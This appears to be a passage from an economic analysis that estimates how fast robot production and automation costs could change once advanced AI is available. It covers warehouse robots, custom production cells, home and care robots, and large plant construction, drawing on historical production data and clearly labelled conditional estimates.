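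Humanoid production is growing faster than anything in the table. Epoch AI estimates that it doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, a pace that would bring ten doublings in five years. But Epoch AI warns that this trend starts from a tiny base and is probably anomalous. Production of robot dogs, which have more established uses such as inspection and security, doubled every ten months.

A sudden jump in demand could speed up the slower industries. In the wars and emergencies that Epoch AI considers most comparable, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. If the same happened with established types of robot, their yearly output would double every 10 to 16 months. Growth might be faster still if advanced AI ran the factories.

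*The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, describes an acute wartime shortage of managers and engineers. It cites a study that listed the time companies needed to build up their management among the main limits on how fast they could expand. The five leading airframe makers averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. This history suggests that AI managers and engineers that companies could copy would remove much of that limit, but would do less to shorten the time it takes to build plants. Epoch AI notes that the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge government funding.

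Established products would still start slowly. If yearly output of industrial robots doubled every year from its 2025 level, manufacturers would need about three years to double the total they have made so far, which is roughly 8 million.

### How industrial robots have spread

How quickly the number of robots in use doubles depends on retirements as well as sales. *World survey reports boom in robot investment* reports that companies had bought about 1.1 million industrial robots by the end of 1999, of which an estimated 743,000 were still in use. The number in use reached 2.7 million in 2019 and 5 million in 2025. It grew fast enough to double in just under 11 years from 1999 to 2019, and in just under seven years since then.

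The total number of robots ever made has doubled only about three times since 1999, or once every nine years. The International Federation of Robotics expects installations to grow by 9% in 2026. It says easier programming and integration are making robots cheaper to deploy, but doesn't say by how much.

Replacing old equipment takes longer than changing what people buy. Electric cars made up a quarter of new car sales in 2025 but only about 5% of the cars on the road. Early petrol cars spread more quickly because few people had an older car to wear out first. US registrations rose from 458,500 in 1910 to 8.2 million in 1920, doubling every 2.4 years on average, according to FRED's *Automobile Registrations, Passenger Cars, Total for United States*. Robots that take over manual work would also have no older machines to replace, but robots that replace conveyor systems or older robot arms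 would often have to wait for that equipment to wear out.

### Four kinds of automation after advanced AI

The next table applies the model to the ten years after advanced AI becomes available. The results are conditional estimates, not published forecasts. The starting costs, numbers of doublings and learning rates are all judgements, and the three paths have no assigned probabilities. The learning rate for the robot or other equipment is 20%, except on the middle and slow paths for large plants, where it is 10%.

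| Kind of automation and cost at the start | Path | Doublings in ten years | Learning rate for integration, site work and approval | Cost after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robot in a warehouse or factory, $90,000 | Fast | 8 | 15% | $21,000 |
| | Middle | 5 | 10% | $45,000 |
| | Slow | 3 | 5% | $67,000 |
| Custom production cell, $200,000 | Fast | 3 | 10%, after a one-time cut of half | $83,000 |
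| | Middle | 2 | 10% | $150,000 |
| | Slow | 1 | 0% | $186,000 |
| Robot for a home or care, $50,000 | Fast | 4 | 10% | $25,000 |
| | Middle | 3 | 5% | $33,000 |
| | Slow | 1 | −5% | $45,000 |
| Large plant, $5 billion | Fast | 3 | 10% | $3.2 billion |
| | Middle | 2 | 5% | $4.3 billion |
| | Slow | 1 | −5% | $5.0 billion |

**Standard robots in warehouses and factories.** Companies bought 117,000 professional robots for transport and logistics in 2025, according to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). Sales of professional service robots of all kinds rose by 24%. Lafond and colleagues estimate missing past production by dividing one year's output by its growth rate. Here, that gives a starting total of about 500,000 robots. Ten years later, the total would be about 4 million on the slow path, which continues the present growth rate, 16 million on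 the middle path, which roughly matches the growth rate of electric cars, and 128 million on the fast path, which matches Ford's.

Which path robots follow depends on whether they can start work at a new site without an engineer and then keep working without close supervision. Cost alone would not hold back buyers. Under the earlier assumptions about speed, upkeep and supervision, a robot at the end of the ten years would pay for itself in 19 weeks on the fast path and 60 weeks on the slow one, and many companies would accept either.

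The fast path would require more than 50 million robots in its final year. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers already make about 33 million wheeled robots a year, but most of them are vacuum cleaners. Even the fast path is slower than the transition in Binder's model. An early sign of the fast path would be warehouse companies placing repeat orders for hundreds of robots and reporting that each supervisor looks after 20 or more.

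**Custom production cells.** The starting cost is $70,000 for the arm and $130,000 for everything else. Arms have a long production history, so even the fast path has only three doublings of cumulative output. That would require yearly output to grow by about 40% a year for a decade, as smartphone sales did. The middle path requires about 24% a year and the slow path about 5%.

Because there are so few doublings, most of the possible saving has to come from AI doing the engineering. The fast path assumes AI halves integration costs at the start by designing the cell, writing the programs and testing both in simulation. On the slow path, AI makes design cheap, but spending on fixtures, wiring and on-site testing uses up the savings.

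The wartime aircraft programme shows why this work may persist. Factories kept their assembly lines moving by building standard models, which separate modification centres then adapted for deserts, the Arctic or submarine hunting. At their peak these centres employed more than 45,000 people. In 1943 the air force tried to reduce the work to two standard sets of changes, one for Europe and one for the war against Japan, but *The Production Record* reports that this had little success because requests from each theatre kept differing. In January 1944 a B-17 took 18,600 hours to build at Boeing's Seattle plant, while modifying a plane took anywhere from a dozen hours to many hundreds. Customisation was a large burden for the programme but a small part of the labour in each plane, whereas it is most of the cost of a robot cell.

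The price of a repeat job would be the clearest early sign. If integrators quoted half of today's price, with a fixed delivery date, for a cell much like one they had built before, the fast path would look likely. If robot arms got cheaper but quotes stayed the same, the slow path would look likely.

**Homes, care and surgery.** The example starts with a $30,000 robot and $20,000 for set-up, testing and approval. Testing and approval take two years on the fast path, four on the middle path and eight on the slow one. After that, production doubles every two years on all three paths. The delay depends on whether regulators and insurers will let a robot work unsupervised near frail people or children, and whether one approval covers later software updates.

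Low use is a second obstacle in homes. A robot that works 14 hours a week at half human pace replaces about $210 of paid help each week. At $50,000, it takes more than four and a half years to pay for itself, even without upkeep. At $25,000, the fast-path price, it takes more than two years. Care homes could keep a robot busy for most of the day, so they would probably buy before households did. Families might also value a robot for more than the money it saves, as they do a dishwasher.

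The spread of surgical robots depends less on their price, because a robot that needs a surgeon at the controls doesn't save the surgeon's time, however cheap it becomes. The International Federation of Robotics counted close to 16,700 medical robots sold in 2024, 91% more than the year before, but a few large orders could explain a single year's jump. The sign to watch is permission for robots to work alone, such as an insurer covering a care robot on a night shift with no person in the room, or a regulator approving a robot to complete a routine operation by itself.

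**Construction of large plants.** In this case, robots help build a power station, refinery or chip plant. The example plant costs $5 billion, with $2 billion for equipment and $3 billion for engineering, site work and approval. If companies have already built ten plants of one design, the three paths bring the total to 80, 40 or 20 plants.

On the fast path, builders keep the design fixed and move most of the work into factories, where repeated modules can reach a learning rate of 20%. On the middle path, robots do more of the digging, lifting and welding, but engineers still adapt each plant to its site. The slow path repeats some of the American nuclear experience, with design changes and new approvals adding more cost than the robots save.

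Even on the fast path, cost falls by only about a third in ten years. If each plant takes four years to build, the first plants to use lessons from finished ones won't open until year eight. AI could shorten construction by finding mistakes in the drawings and scheduling crews better, and robots could work through the night. Those savings would appear first in the hours worked on site. If the third plant of a design needs clearly fewer hours than the first, and its builders have made no major design changes, the costs of the plants behind the robots may have started to fall.
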